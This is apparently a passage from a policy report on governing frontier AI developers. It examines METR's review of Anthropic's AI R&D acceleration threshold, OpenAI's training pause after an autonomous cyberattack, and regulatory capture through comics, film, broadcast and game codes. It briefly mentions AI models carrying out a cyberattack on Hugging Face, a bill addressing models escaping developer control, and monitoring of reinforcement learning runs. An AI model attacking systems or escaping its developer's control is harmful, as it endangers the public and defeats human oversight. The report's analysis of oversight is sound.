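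METR had both versions, and calculated from figures in the private one that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the ninefold example, the gain in a year would then be 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and no available test could reliably detect the difference. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". On 5 November it published its view that the report had understated the acceleration and that the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

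METR made its own estimate using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

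Anthropic could have defended either answer with these numbers. The numbers also measure progress mainly on tasks with clear right answers, while the threshold concerns overall progress. METR based its conclusions largely on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative.

The company's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, because good evidence of how AI speeds up research also shows how to do it. But it means outsiders may get the least evidence about this threshold when it matters most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version.

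Anthropic wrote in a securities filing early that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, argued that Anthropic had already met it. Four days later the company declared that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

Anthropic did not concede that it had been wrong in August. Under the policy, a doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it, and an outsider can't tell from the published documents when Anthropic's managers first expected one.

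The date matters because the policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted report only if the report covers a model past the threshold. Anthropic placed itself below the threshold in August, which kept the review optional. METR reviewed the report anyway, with the company's cooperation.

The evidence doesn't prove a breach. Anthropic's best estimate was below two, and it showed METR the passage that cast doubt on its public wording. The clearer failing was that everyone else couldn't tell from the August report how close the company thought it was to the threshold. METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so even if Anthropic declared the threshold late, there is no sign that the delay caused harm.

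### Did OpenAI pause training under its framework?

In August 2026 several news organisations reported that OpenAI had paused training for safety reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) linked the decision to the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's safety framework required the pause, this would be a rare case of a voluntary AI rule stopping work that a company wanted to do.

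OpenAI's own account supports part of that interpretation. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face attack and "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Smaller runs continued.

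The framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, but OpenAI did not declare that Astra had reached that level until 1 September. The Hugging Face attack, which involved other models, might have caused a pause even without a threshold. The framework probably contributed to the decision to pause, since it gave OpenAI a reason to tighten security before the evidence was complete, but there is not enough evidence to say that it forced the company to stop.

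OpenAI did announce some measures that a reviewer could check. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists a new monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The system covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power that activity used. An auditor with access to the logs could confirm the response times fairly easily.

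The public could not verify OpenAI's account of the pause. Liu reports that some online commentators asked how anyone outside the company could know that the safeguards were ready, and that others wondered whether labs might start using safety as an excuse for disappointing training runs. Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Nobody outside could measure that delay, because OpenAI had not published dates for those models. The embedded assessors might have been able to compare the company's plans with its training records, but OpenAI did not announce its agreements with them until November.

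## Who controls the rule-making body

METR could judge whether Anthropic had crossed a research threshold that Anthropic itself had written. Good compliance doesn't show that a rule serves the public, because a company or an industry office can faithfully apply a rule that exists mainly to hurt a competitor.

A rule-making body is captured when some interest controls it and turns it away from its stated purpose. Suppose a country's toy makers run a safety board. Doctors ask it to ban small magnets that children swallow, and the board honestly agrees because their evidence is convincing. A magnet company then lobbies for a year's delay and gets six months. This is ordinary influence, because the board could have refused. But if the largest maker of plastic toys chooses the board's staff, and the board bans wooden toys over splinters that rarely hurt anyone, the board probably serves that company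 instead of children.

To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask who wrote the rule, who paid for it, who gained from it, and whether its stated purpose would have required it. Industry experts often write their industry's rules because they know the product, and a good rule can still make its author richer. The last question therefore matters most, although answering it requires guessing what an impartial body would have done.

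### EC Comics and "Judgment Day"

John Goldwater, the publisher of Archie, helped found the association behind the Comics Code and was its president for about 25 years. Archie comics were about high school teenagers, so a ban on horror barely affected his business. William Gaines's company, EC, depended heavily on horror and crime. In 1954 Gaines had urged the other publishers to unite against censorship. They united to write a code instead, and he came to believe that they had aimed its ban on "horror" and "terror" in titles at him.

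Comics publishers wrote the code and paid for the office that applied it, and those without horror titles stood to gain when horror left the newsstands. The code's purpose of protecting young readers clearly supported limits on gore. It was a weaker reason to ban words such as "horror" from titles, since a word on a cover doesn't harm readers. But parents and wholesalers saw the title first, so publishers who wanted to reassure them had some reason to change it.

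The details don't fit a plot against EC very well. Of the five crime and horror titles that EC gave up, only *The Vault of Horror* contained "horror" or "terror", and Gaines announced the end of all five in September, weeks before the association adopted the code. Harvey Comics joined the association and lost *Tomb of Terror*. Atlas, which later became Marvel, also joined, although it published more horror comics than EC did. Another rule, against printing "crime" much larger than the rest of a title, mainly affected a different competitor's *Crime Does Not Pay*.

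A rule that is a nuisance to one company can ruin another. Among comics publishers, Harvey could fall back on Casper the Friendly Ghost, and Atlas on westerns and romances.

Defenders of the code reply that EC was the industry's real political liability. Senator Kefauver had confronted Gaines, not Goldwater, with a cover showing a severed head, and as long as EC sold such covers, every publisher shared the blame. This is a good reply on gore, because even a publisher with no wish to hurt EC would have wanted those covers gone.

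The association's treatment of "Judgment Day" is harder to defend. In this story, which EC first published in 1953, an astronaut from Earth inspects a planet of robots to see whether it may join a galactic republic. The orange robots force the blue ones into a separate part of town and into worse jobs, although the two kinds are identical under their coloured shells. The astronaut turns the planet down. In the last panel he takes off his helmet, and readers see that he is black.

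When Gaines wanted to reprint the story under the code, the code's administrator, Charles Murphy, objected. According to Al Feldstein, who wrote the story, Murphy said the astronaut could not be black, and later asked EC at least to remove the beads of sweat from his face. The code did not forbid black characters, and its ban on attacks on racial groups was, if anything, a reason to approve the story.

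The code's purpose did not require the objection, but no competitor obviously gained from it, because EC was already close to giving up comic books. Murphy may have been prejudiced, afraid of complaints from the South, or tired of Gaines, but most of the evidence comes from EC's side. He seems to have abused his office, but there is no good evidence that Goldwater or anyone else prompted him.

### Catholics and the film Code

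Outsiders had much more say over the film Code. The Jesuit priest Daniel Lord drafted it with Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published a film trade paper. According to Piepenburg, film executives worked with Lord and Will Hays on the final version. One of the Code's principles was that films must not ridicule "law, natural or human". Natural law is the idea, central to Catholic moral teaching, that people can work out right and wrong by reasoning about human nature. From 1934 Joseph Breen, another Catholic, applied the Code for most of the next twenty years.

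Only about one American in six was Catholic, yet these men's views on marriage shaped what everyone could watch. The Code required producers to uphold the sanctity of marriage and never make adultery attractive, in films for adults as well as in cartoons. Its aim was that no film should lower the standards of anyone who saw it. Protecting children alone would have required far less, perhaps only an age limit. An aim as broad as the Code's can justify almost any moral rule, which makes it very hard to show that someone has diverted the Code from its purpose.

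The marriage rules were probably closer to a bargain between the studios and the Catholic Church than to capture by the Church. Many Protestants also agreed with the rules. The studios paid Breen's salary and could have dismissed him, but they kept him partly because the Catholics who had threatened a boycott trusted him. This arrangement gave the Church a sympathetic administrator and reduced the studios' risk of a boycott.

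The Code's ban on showing sexual relationships between black and white people had a different origin. "Miscegenation", as Americans then called it, was on the 1927 list of subjects that censors were cutting, three years before Lord's draft. About thirty states prohibited interracial marriage at the time, but Catholic church law did not.

Breen enforced this ban too. In 1934 he objected to Universal's *Imitation of Life*, in which a light-skinned black girl passes for white, because her ancestry implied such a relationship. He told the studio that the story violated the Code and was dangerous for the industry. In this case, the film companies' own interest in continuing to sell films in the South distorted the Code.

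Piepenburg reports that Breen's office rejected a planned film of *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about a fascist dictator in America, for its overall theme, despite numerous changes. The Code's rules on sex and crime gave little reason to reject it, but the studios still sold films in Germany and Italy, so money may also explain the decision.

Independent producers complained that the office favoured the big studios. In 1946 Mary Pickford, the former film star who co-owned United Artists, charged that the office applied the Code differently to the five largest companies and to independents. When Howard Hughes sued over *The Outlaw*, he alleged that his film and its advertising resembled material the association had approved for the big five. The judge praised the association's moral aims and called Hughes's object "a selfish one".

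Piepenburg sees the case as evidence that the major studios used the Code to hold independents back. It is weak evidence, because Hughes had used pictures that the association had rejected. But the judge's praise for the association's aims didn't answer the complaint. Answering it would have required comparing how the office treated many films with similar content.

### Do the big studios get gentler ratings?

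*The Ratings Game* (Waguespack and Sorenson, 2011) made that comparison for the ratings that replaced the Code in 1968. It found that films from members of the studios' association received more lenient ratings than independent films with the same level of content, as measured by scores from Kids-in-Mind, a website for parents. For a film with a moderate score of 12 out of 30, an R "might be twice as likely" if an independent distributed it, according to a press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2010).

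Distributors have good reason to care about ratings. According to figures Piepenburg cites, films open to all ages averaged $67 million at the American box office between 2000 and 2011, while films with a restricted rating averaged $34 million. The films differed in other ways too, so the rating doesn't explain the whole gap.

The big studios have several ways to influence the system. According to Piepenburg, the chairman of their association picks the head of the ratings board, with the approval of the theatre owners' president. The head then picks the raters, between eight and thirteen parents whose names and votes stay secret. A producer who dislikes a rating can appeal to a board made up mostly of people from the industry, and needs two-thirds of its votes to win. Independents can put forward up to two members of the appeals board, but only if the studios' association and the theatre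 owners approve them and the independents agree to submit all their films for rating.

None of this proves that raters favour the companies whose association employs them. Waguespack and Sorenson also found gentler ratings for films whose producers and directors were well connected in the industry, which suggests that raters may favour prestige, either as well as or instead of membership in the association. Studios may also be better at getting the rating they want, since producers can cut and resubmit a film as often as they like. Matt Stone, co-creator of *South Park*, has said that the board gave him no specific advice when his independent comedy *Orgazmo* got the most restrictive rating, but sent detailed notes on the *South Park* film, which Paramount released. If that is typical, two films with the same content on first submission could end up with different ratings, even if the raters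 judged every version fairly.

The 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* brought the complaint to a wider public. The reviewer at Larsen on Film accepted its charge of favouritism towards studios but doubted it would bother ordinary filmgoers.

The ratings body usually answers the charge of bias by saying that its raters are ordinary parents. CARA's *American Parents Views on Movie Ratings 2025* (2026) calls them "an independent group of parents". Jack Valenti, who set up the system, said he wanted "people who can put themselves in the shoes of a parent", not social scientists. The raters may well be independent in that they don't work for a studio, but this doesn't explain why similar films get different ratings. The association could test for bias by showing some raters each film without its logos and credits. Raters would still recognize some films by their famous actors, but many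 independent films don't have any.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

AI developers control their frameworks more completely than the studios control film ratings, because each company writes its own thresholds and judges its own results. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including the American system for medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. Rost called the frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. This is one analyst's judgement, but it is hard to dispute on accountability, which Rost says requires outsiders who can see what a company did, demand reasons and impose consequences. On their own, the frameworks give outsiders some information but almost no power to impose consequences.

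A company that writes rules for itself has a conflict of interest, but it has no separate body to capture. Capture becomes possible once companies share a rule-making body or a law. For example, the six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. If governments or customers later expected every developer to meet those standards, the six companies would have set rules for competitors that had no part in writing them.

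### The dispute over Anthropic's proposals

Most of the argument about regulatory capture in AI concerns laws that companies ask for. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies seeking regulation might want to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said hurt startups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", and the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

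Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and said open-source models were also being harmed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. He also said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) mostly sided with Amodei. He argued that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

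In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and could let the government block training or releases. Sacks again called this "regulatory capture". In a reply quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he said the measures were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

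Sacks has a point about fixed costs. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate in August, but half of revenue for a startup with $40 million. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, however, the startup pays nothing, and the smallest company covered pays 4% of its revenue. Whether the plan would crush startups therefore depends mostly on whom the final law exempts.

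Open-weight developers can't recall published weights if the government later blocks a model. Exemptions based on size may not solve this problem, because large companies face it too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small downloadable models. A rule that burdens open-weight models more heavily could therefore serve both the law's purpose and Anthropic's business.

The effect of the waiting period is also less clear than either side suggests. It would take valuable time from a leading developer, but if everyone had to wait 75 days between models, a company three months ahead of its rivals would keep its lead and no longer need to worry about one of them overtaking it. Anthropic has already accepted some delay alone. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote that the company had pushed back its release schedule and postponed the first stage of training its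 next model by six weeks. This counts somewhat against the idea that its concern is only a pretext, though the company chose the delay and could end it at any time.

### The opposite complaint

Safety advocates think Anthropic has asked for too little. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also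 override some state AI safety laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the company's business interests were winning out over safety. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim thought the bill had better provisions on security and automated AI research than the rival FRONTIER Act. He also thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a capricious government, which is understandable after the forced withdrawals in June.

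Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in comments reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the draft left the government's export controls intact. He argued that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever used it. He said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws to leave states a larger role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz answered that a dangerous model has to be taken down first and argued about in court afterwards.

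The draft does rather badly on the four questions. Anthropic, which the law would cover, wrote it, could pay its own evaluators, and would gain protection from state laws and sudden federal orders. A court hearing is a reasonable safeguard against abuse, but judges would be told to weigh the harm of blocking a model and not the harm of allowing it, which was unnecessary in a law meant to prevent catastrophes. Still, this was a proposal, and Anthropic didn't control Congress. Asking for a favourable law is lobbying, and it would take more evidence to show that the company had captured the lawmakers.

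Sacks believes Anthropic wants rules so demanding that only large companies can comply, while Hashim believes Anthropic's draft was too lenient. Both could be right if the burden fell mainly on other companies, but the self-certified evaluators Hashim objects to would presumably be cheap for rivals too.

### What would show capture

Internal documents would be the best evidence, as they were when the FTC examined the marketing of violent films. A memo showing that Anthropic's staff chose an exemption level because it would subject a particular competitor to the rules would be much stronger evidence than a speech by Sacks or Amodei. Congressional investigators could request such records.

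Drafts and votes are easier to get. If a company supported a safety law until legislators exempted its smaller rivals, and then opposed it, hurting those rivals was probably part of the law's appeal. If it kept supporting a law after legislators added a requirement that cost it more than anyone else, that would be evidence against capture. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute between leading developers over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The dispute makes it less likely that the leading companies are working together to shape the rules, but one company could still be seeking rules that suit it.

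A fall in the number of AI companies would be weak evidence that safety frameworks favor established developers. Amodei expects AI to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power, and that would happen even without regulation. A better test, modeled on research on film ratings, would give evaluators the same results and safeguards under different developers' names and check whether well-known companies, or those that pay the evaluators, get more lenient verdicts.

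## Antitrust law, government pressure and legal backing

A rule-making body can treat every company fairly and still have no way to punish one that breaks the rules. Companies could agree on penalties, but in the United States, rivals who agree to restrict what they sell may break antitrust law, which protects competition. If they agree because an official pressured them, a court may also treat their rules as state action, which means the companies' conduct counts as the government's own and is subject to the same constitutional limits.

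A code without penalties avoids most of this trouble, but companies tend to ignore it, as many film producers ignored the 1927 list and radio stations ignored the 1929 code. American broadcasters gave their television code penalties, and they had to defend it in court on both grounds between 1975 and 1982.

### The Family Viewing Hour

In June 1974 the House Appropriations Committee told the FCC, the broadcasting regulator, to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children from violence and obscenity on television. The FCC's staff suggested formal steps, such as proposing a rule. Its chairman, Richard Wiley, feared that many of these steps would conflict with the First Amendment and with a statute that forbids the FCC to censor programmes, so he tried to persuade the networks instead. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc* (Sneed,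 1979), an appeals judge later counted five meetings, three speeches and several telephone calls. In the speeches Wiley urged the industry to act and warned that the government might have to step in if it did not.

At the end of 1974, CBS asked the broadcasters' association to add a family viewing policy to its code, and the association announced one in April 1975. Between 7 and 9 p.m. Eastern time, stations would not show entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience. MacCarthy reports that broadcasters argued less about the policy than about who would enforce it. The code's board gave the final say to the association, not to each station.

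That autumn the networks moved most of their action shows to later hours. CBS moved its comedy *All in the Family* to 9 p.m., though it called this an ordinary scheduling decision. On 30 October the Writers Guild of America and others sued the FCC, the three networks and the association. The company that produced *All in the Family* sued separately for damages.

The trial judge ruled largely for the writers in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (Ferguson, 1976). He found that Wiley's threats had caused the networks and the association to adopt a policy they did not want. He held that the FCC had violated both the First Amendment and the statute that requires agencies to give public notice and hear comments before making a rule. He held that the networks and the association had also violated the First Amendment. Their conduct counted as the government's because the FCC had pressured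 them and they had worked with it to override the judgment of individual stations.

Ferguson's ruling still allowed any station to adopt a family hour if it made the decision itself, even if the idea had come from an official. He refused to order CBS to move *All in the Family* back or to declare every FCC programming suggestion illegal. He objected to the threats, and to an arrangement in which hundreds of licensed stations handed their decisions to one private board.

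He also held that the networks and the association could owe damages, but that sovereign immunity protected the FCC. A company that gave in to an official could therefore be liable even though the official's agency was not.

In 1979 an appeals court set the judgment aside without deciding whether Wiley had coerced anyone. It thought the FCC should consider the dispute first because the case depended on the extent of the agency's powers. Sneed also doubted two claims the 1976 ruling relied on, that only individual stations may decide what to broadcast and that Wiley's pressure had caused the policy. In September 1983 the FCC concluded that Wiley, its former chairman, had not coerced the industry. Ferguson had warned that letting the FCC decide the facts about its own conduct would be unfair, which is a good reason to give its finding little weight.

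No higher court settled whether the Family Viewing Hour was state action. According to the FTC's later summary of the law, *First Amendment Issues in Public Debate Over Governmental Regulation of Entertainment Media*, the First Amendment normally does not restrict private self-regulation, but it does if the government has used "coercive power" or encouraged the conduct so strongly that a court can fairly attribute it to the government. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may try to persuade companies but may not threaten them to suppress someone else's speech.

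A frontier safety framework mostly limits what a developer does with its own product, so official pressure is most likely to harm the developer, which may prefer not to sue people who can block its next release. The First Amendment would matter more if officials pushed developers to make their models withhold lawful opinions, since users could then complain of censorship. Ferguson's complaint about procedure fits the events of summer 2026 better than a First Amendment complaint does. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, not because of a published rule that the public had been able to comment on.

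### The case about commercials

On 14 June 1979 the Justice Department sued the broadcasters' association over the code's advertising rules. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), the suit challenged three kinds of rule: a cap on the minutes of advertising in each hour, limits on the number of breaks and the number of commercials in a row, and a ban on promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. The suit did not challenge the code's rules on sex, violence or other programme content.

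American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition.

In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982), decided on 3 March 1982, the judge found only the two-product rule illegal per se. Under the rule, a company that wanted to split a 30-second commercial between soap and shampoo had to buy a full minute. If 30 seconds cost $100,000 and a minute cost twice that, the company had to pay broadcasters an extra $100,000. Greene thought the difference could well be larger on a popular network programme. The rule most hurt small firms trying to launch a second product, since bigger rivals could afford the minute.

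The judge sent the other two sets of rules to trial. Stations had limited airtime and had to serve the public interest to keep their licences, so they might have sold no more advertising without the code than with it. In that case, the caps would not have raised prices. The parties settled before the trial, so the court never decided whether they had.

The association argued that the code was voluntary, a defence that matters for AI. Greene replied that the association monitored stations, could suspend those that broke the code, and had itself said that advertisers needed to comply to get onto the networks. The enforcement that made the code worth having therefore weakened the association's claim that it was voluntary.

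The association also argued that the rules served viewers, who did not want more commercials. Greene held that this was irrelevant even if true. In 1978 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids led to unsafe work. Courts could consider how an agreement affected competition, but only Congress could decide that some other public interest mattered more.

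Finally, the association pointed out that officials had approved of self-regulation. The FCC had praised the caps on advertising in children's programmes. Greene left open until trial whether that praise mattered, but the FCC could not give anyone immunity from antitrust law.

### How the code ended and what Congress did next

The two sides agreed on terms in July 1982, and the court approved them on 23 November. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) contained no admission by either side. It required the association to drop all three kinds of rule and barred it from adopting similar ones. Each broadcaster could still set its own advertising limits, and broadcasters could still lobby together for a law. The association planned to ask the appeals court to vacate the March ruling as moot, and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed not to object.

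The association could have kept the rest of its code, including the rules on violence, but it dropped everything shortly afterwards. MacCarthy attributes this partly to the two adverse rulings, partly to broadcasters' growing sense that they had full First Amendment rights, and partly to a less regulatory mood at the FCC. Antitrust law was therefore only one cause, though a serious one, because anyone injured by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage. There was also less reason to keep the code once the FCC no longer seemed likely to regulate.

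Senator Orrin Hatch later overstated the ruling. At a hearing in 2000, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Violence in the Media* (2001), he said that the court had found the broadcasters' "joint code of conduct relating to television advertising" unlawful, but Judge Greene had condemned only one rule, about short commercials.

In the late 1980s Senator Paul Simon asked network representatives why they would not agree on standards for violence, and they told him antitrust law was a problem. At the end of 1990 Congress passed a three-year antitrust exemption that let networks, stations, cable companies and their trade associations meet and write joint standards to reduce violence on television.

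The networks were slow to use the exemption. The broadcasters' association had already published some principles that June, but promised not to interpret or enforce them. A few meetings in 1991 produced no common position with the cable companies. ABC, CBS and NBC issued joint standards only in December 1992, after a year of mounting public concern. In 1993, with the exemption about to expire, the Justice Department suggested that the industry could go on cooperating without it. The legal risk had probably been smaller than the networks claimed, and removing it did not make them want a code. Hatch remarked in 2000 that people in the entertainment industry had raised antitrust worries "sometimes with glee".

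### What the FTC thought was lawful

In 1999 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to let film, music and game companies write and enforce joint guidelines without antitrust liability, but the bill never became law. The FTC (2000) said companies did not need an antitrust exemption for codes that banned marketing to children and punished violators.

*Application of Antitrust Principles to Voluntary Industry Efforts to Restrict Marketing*, an appendix to its report on violent entertainment, explains that a rating is the safest kind of joint action because it informs buyers and leaves companies free to sell what they like. In 1970 an independent producer asked a court to make Paramount distribute his unrated film of *Tropic of Cancer*, and the court declined.

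An agreement not to sell certain products to children carries more antitrust risk, since rivals are jointly giving up sales. But it costs them money, unlike the broadcasters' two-product rule, which made them money, so they are less likely to be using child protection as cover for raising prices.

Penalties raise the antitrust risk further. In its appendix, the FTC said that expelling a member would seriously harm competition only if the company needed membership to compete and there were so few other companies that losing one would affect competition. The FTC thought neither was likely in entertainment. Giving the accused company a fair hearing would also reduce the risk. Robert Pitofsky, the FTC's chairman, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would start to worry if producers jointly refused to supply a shop that sold adult games to children.

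This was an agency's opinion, which does not bind a judge, and it depended on a widely shared view that children need special protection. The opinion is less reassuring for AI companies, because only a handful build the most capable models and losing one could greatly reduce competition. If cloud providers or insurers insisted on approval from a joint body, a developer would also need that approval to stay in business.

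### Brown and the European game ratings

A statute can impose penalties that companies cannot safely agree on among themselves. American courts have left little room for this in entertainment. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

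Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that games have the same First Amendment protection as books and films, and that violence, unlike sexual obscenity, is not an exception to that protection. California therefore had to show that its law was necessary to solve a real problem. Its studies found at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on behaviour, and the law ignored other violent entertainment. Two more justices voted against the law only because they found its definition of a violent game too vague.

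The industry's ratings helped defeat the statute. Scalia cited the FTC's undercover shopping tests, in which retailers by 2009 were refusing to sell Mature-rated games about 80% of the time, and he thought the remaining gap too small to justify a law. Good compliance with a voluntary code can make it harder for a government to replace the code with a law.

*Brown* also removed much of the threat that had encouraged the industry to comply. Compliance had nevertheless risen further by the FTC's last survey, two years after the decision, although two years is a short time in which to judge the effect.

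Britain and Germany use co-regulation for games, in which a public authority backs ratings that the industry helps to run. Since July 2012 it has been a crime for British shops to sell a disc rated PEGI 12, 16 or 18 to anyone below that age. The Video Standards Council, which began as an industry initiative, applies the PEGI criteria and can keep a game out of shops by refusing it a certificate. But the law covers only physical copies, and most people now download their games.

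Germany gives officials a larger role. The industry's ratings body, the USK, organises the examination of games, but since 2003 representatives of the German states have taken part and formally issued the ratings. Shops may sell an unrated game only to adults. Publishers that submit a game get some legal certainty, because the federal authorities cannot later put a rated game on their list of media harmful to young people. Legal backing makes shops obey the ratings but doesn't show that the ratings are right, and critics can point out that publishers have often cut games for the German market to get a rating.

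### Laws that require a frontier safety framework

California's SB 53 applies much the same idea to AI. Under this approach, described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get the power to check. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union (EU) has a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act.

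| Rule | Starts | Main duties of the largest developers | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
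| EU code of practice | AI Act duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Write and follow a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office; report serious incidents | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions |

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their frameworks must explain how they set capability thresholds, reduce risks, protect model weights and use outside evaluators. Developers must also follow their own frameworks, and a company that doesn't is now breaking state law. The law does not specify where to set a threshold or how safe a model must be.

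California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither fine would matter much to a leading developer. In the earlier example of a month's delay, only a threatened loss of more than $1 billion would deter a breach. California's maximum fine is about a thousandth of that, unless one decision counts as a great many violations.

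The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum is $1.95 billion. That would be enough in the example, if officials were willing to impose it.

SB 53, however, is meant mainly to produce evidence for better rules, through published frameworks and incident reports, rather than to deter. Ziosi and colleagues present it as an answer to a dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They say the law "should not be the final chapter", and that California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and assess companies' claims.

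A law of this kind can also make frameworks worse. A developer that faces a fine for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less, or to word its promises so vaguely that Illinois's auditors could not find a breach. The EU code is less vulnerable to this because the AI Office can question whether a framework is good enough. But developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

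American disclosure laws may also face a First Amendment challenge. The FTC noted in 2000 that a compulsory rating system would raise a compelled speech problem, because it would make companies express a judgment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they treated categories such as hate speech. A state could probably more easily defend a duty to report a stolen model or a cyberattack, because such a report is closer to a plain statement of fact.

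### A joint standards body

In September 2026 The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an industry standards body. The talks had started before Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. A standards body could give buyers and cloud providers a common test result to look for, much as theatre managers looked for the film seal.

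Publishing a shared test for dangerous capabilities would resemble a rating system and, on the FTC's reasoning, carry little antitrust risk. An agreement among members that their cloud businesses would not host models that failed the test would be much closer to a boycott. A body that wanted real power over developers would therefore have to accept more legal risk or get statutory backing. Federal law limits the damages that some standards organisations can owe, but this limit does not cover the companies taking part.

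The three companies would also be writing tests for their competitors. The FTC's appendix describes a case in which makers of metal pipe manipulated a certification process to keep plastic pipe off the market. If companies that mostly sell access to closed models decided that a model is safe only if its developer can withdraw it, makers of open-weight models would have a similar complaint. The rule might still be justified, and giving independent experts a real vote would make it easier to believe that safety was the reason for it.

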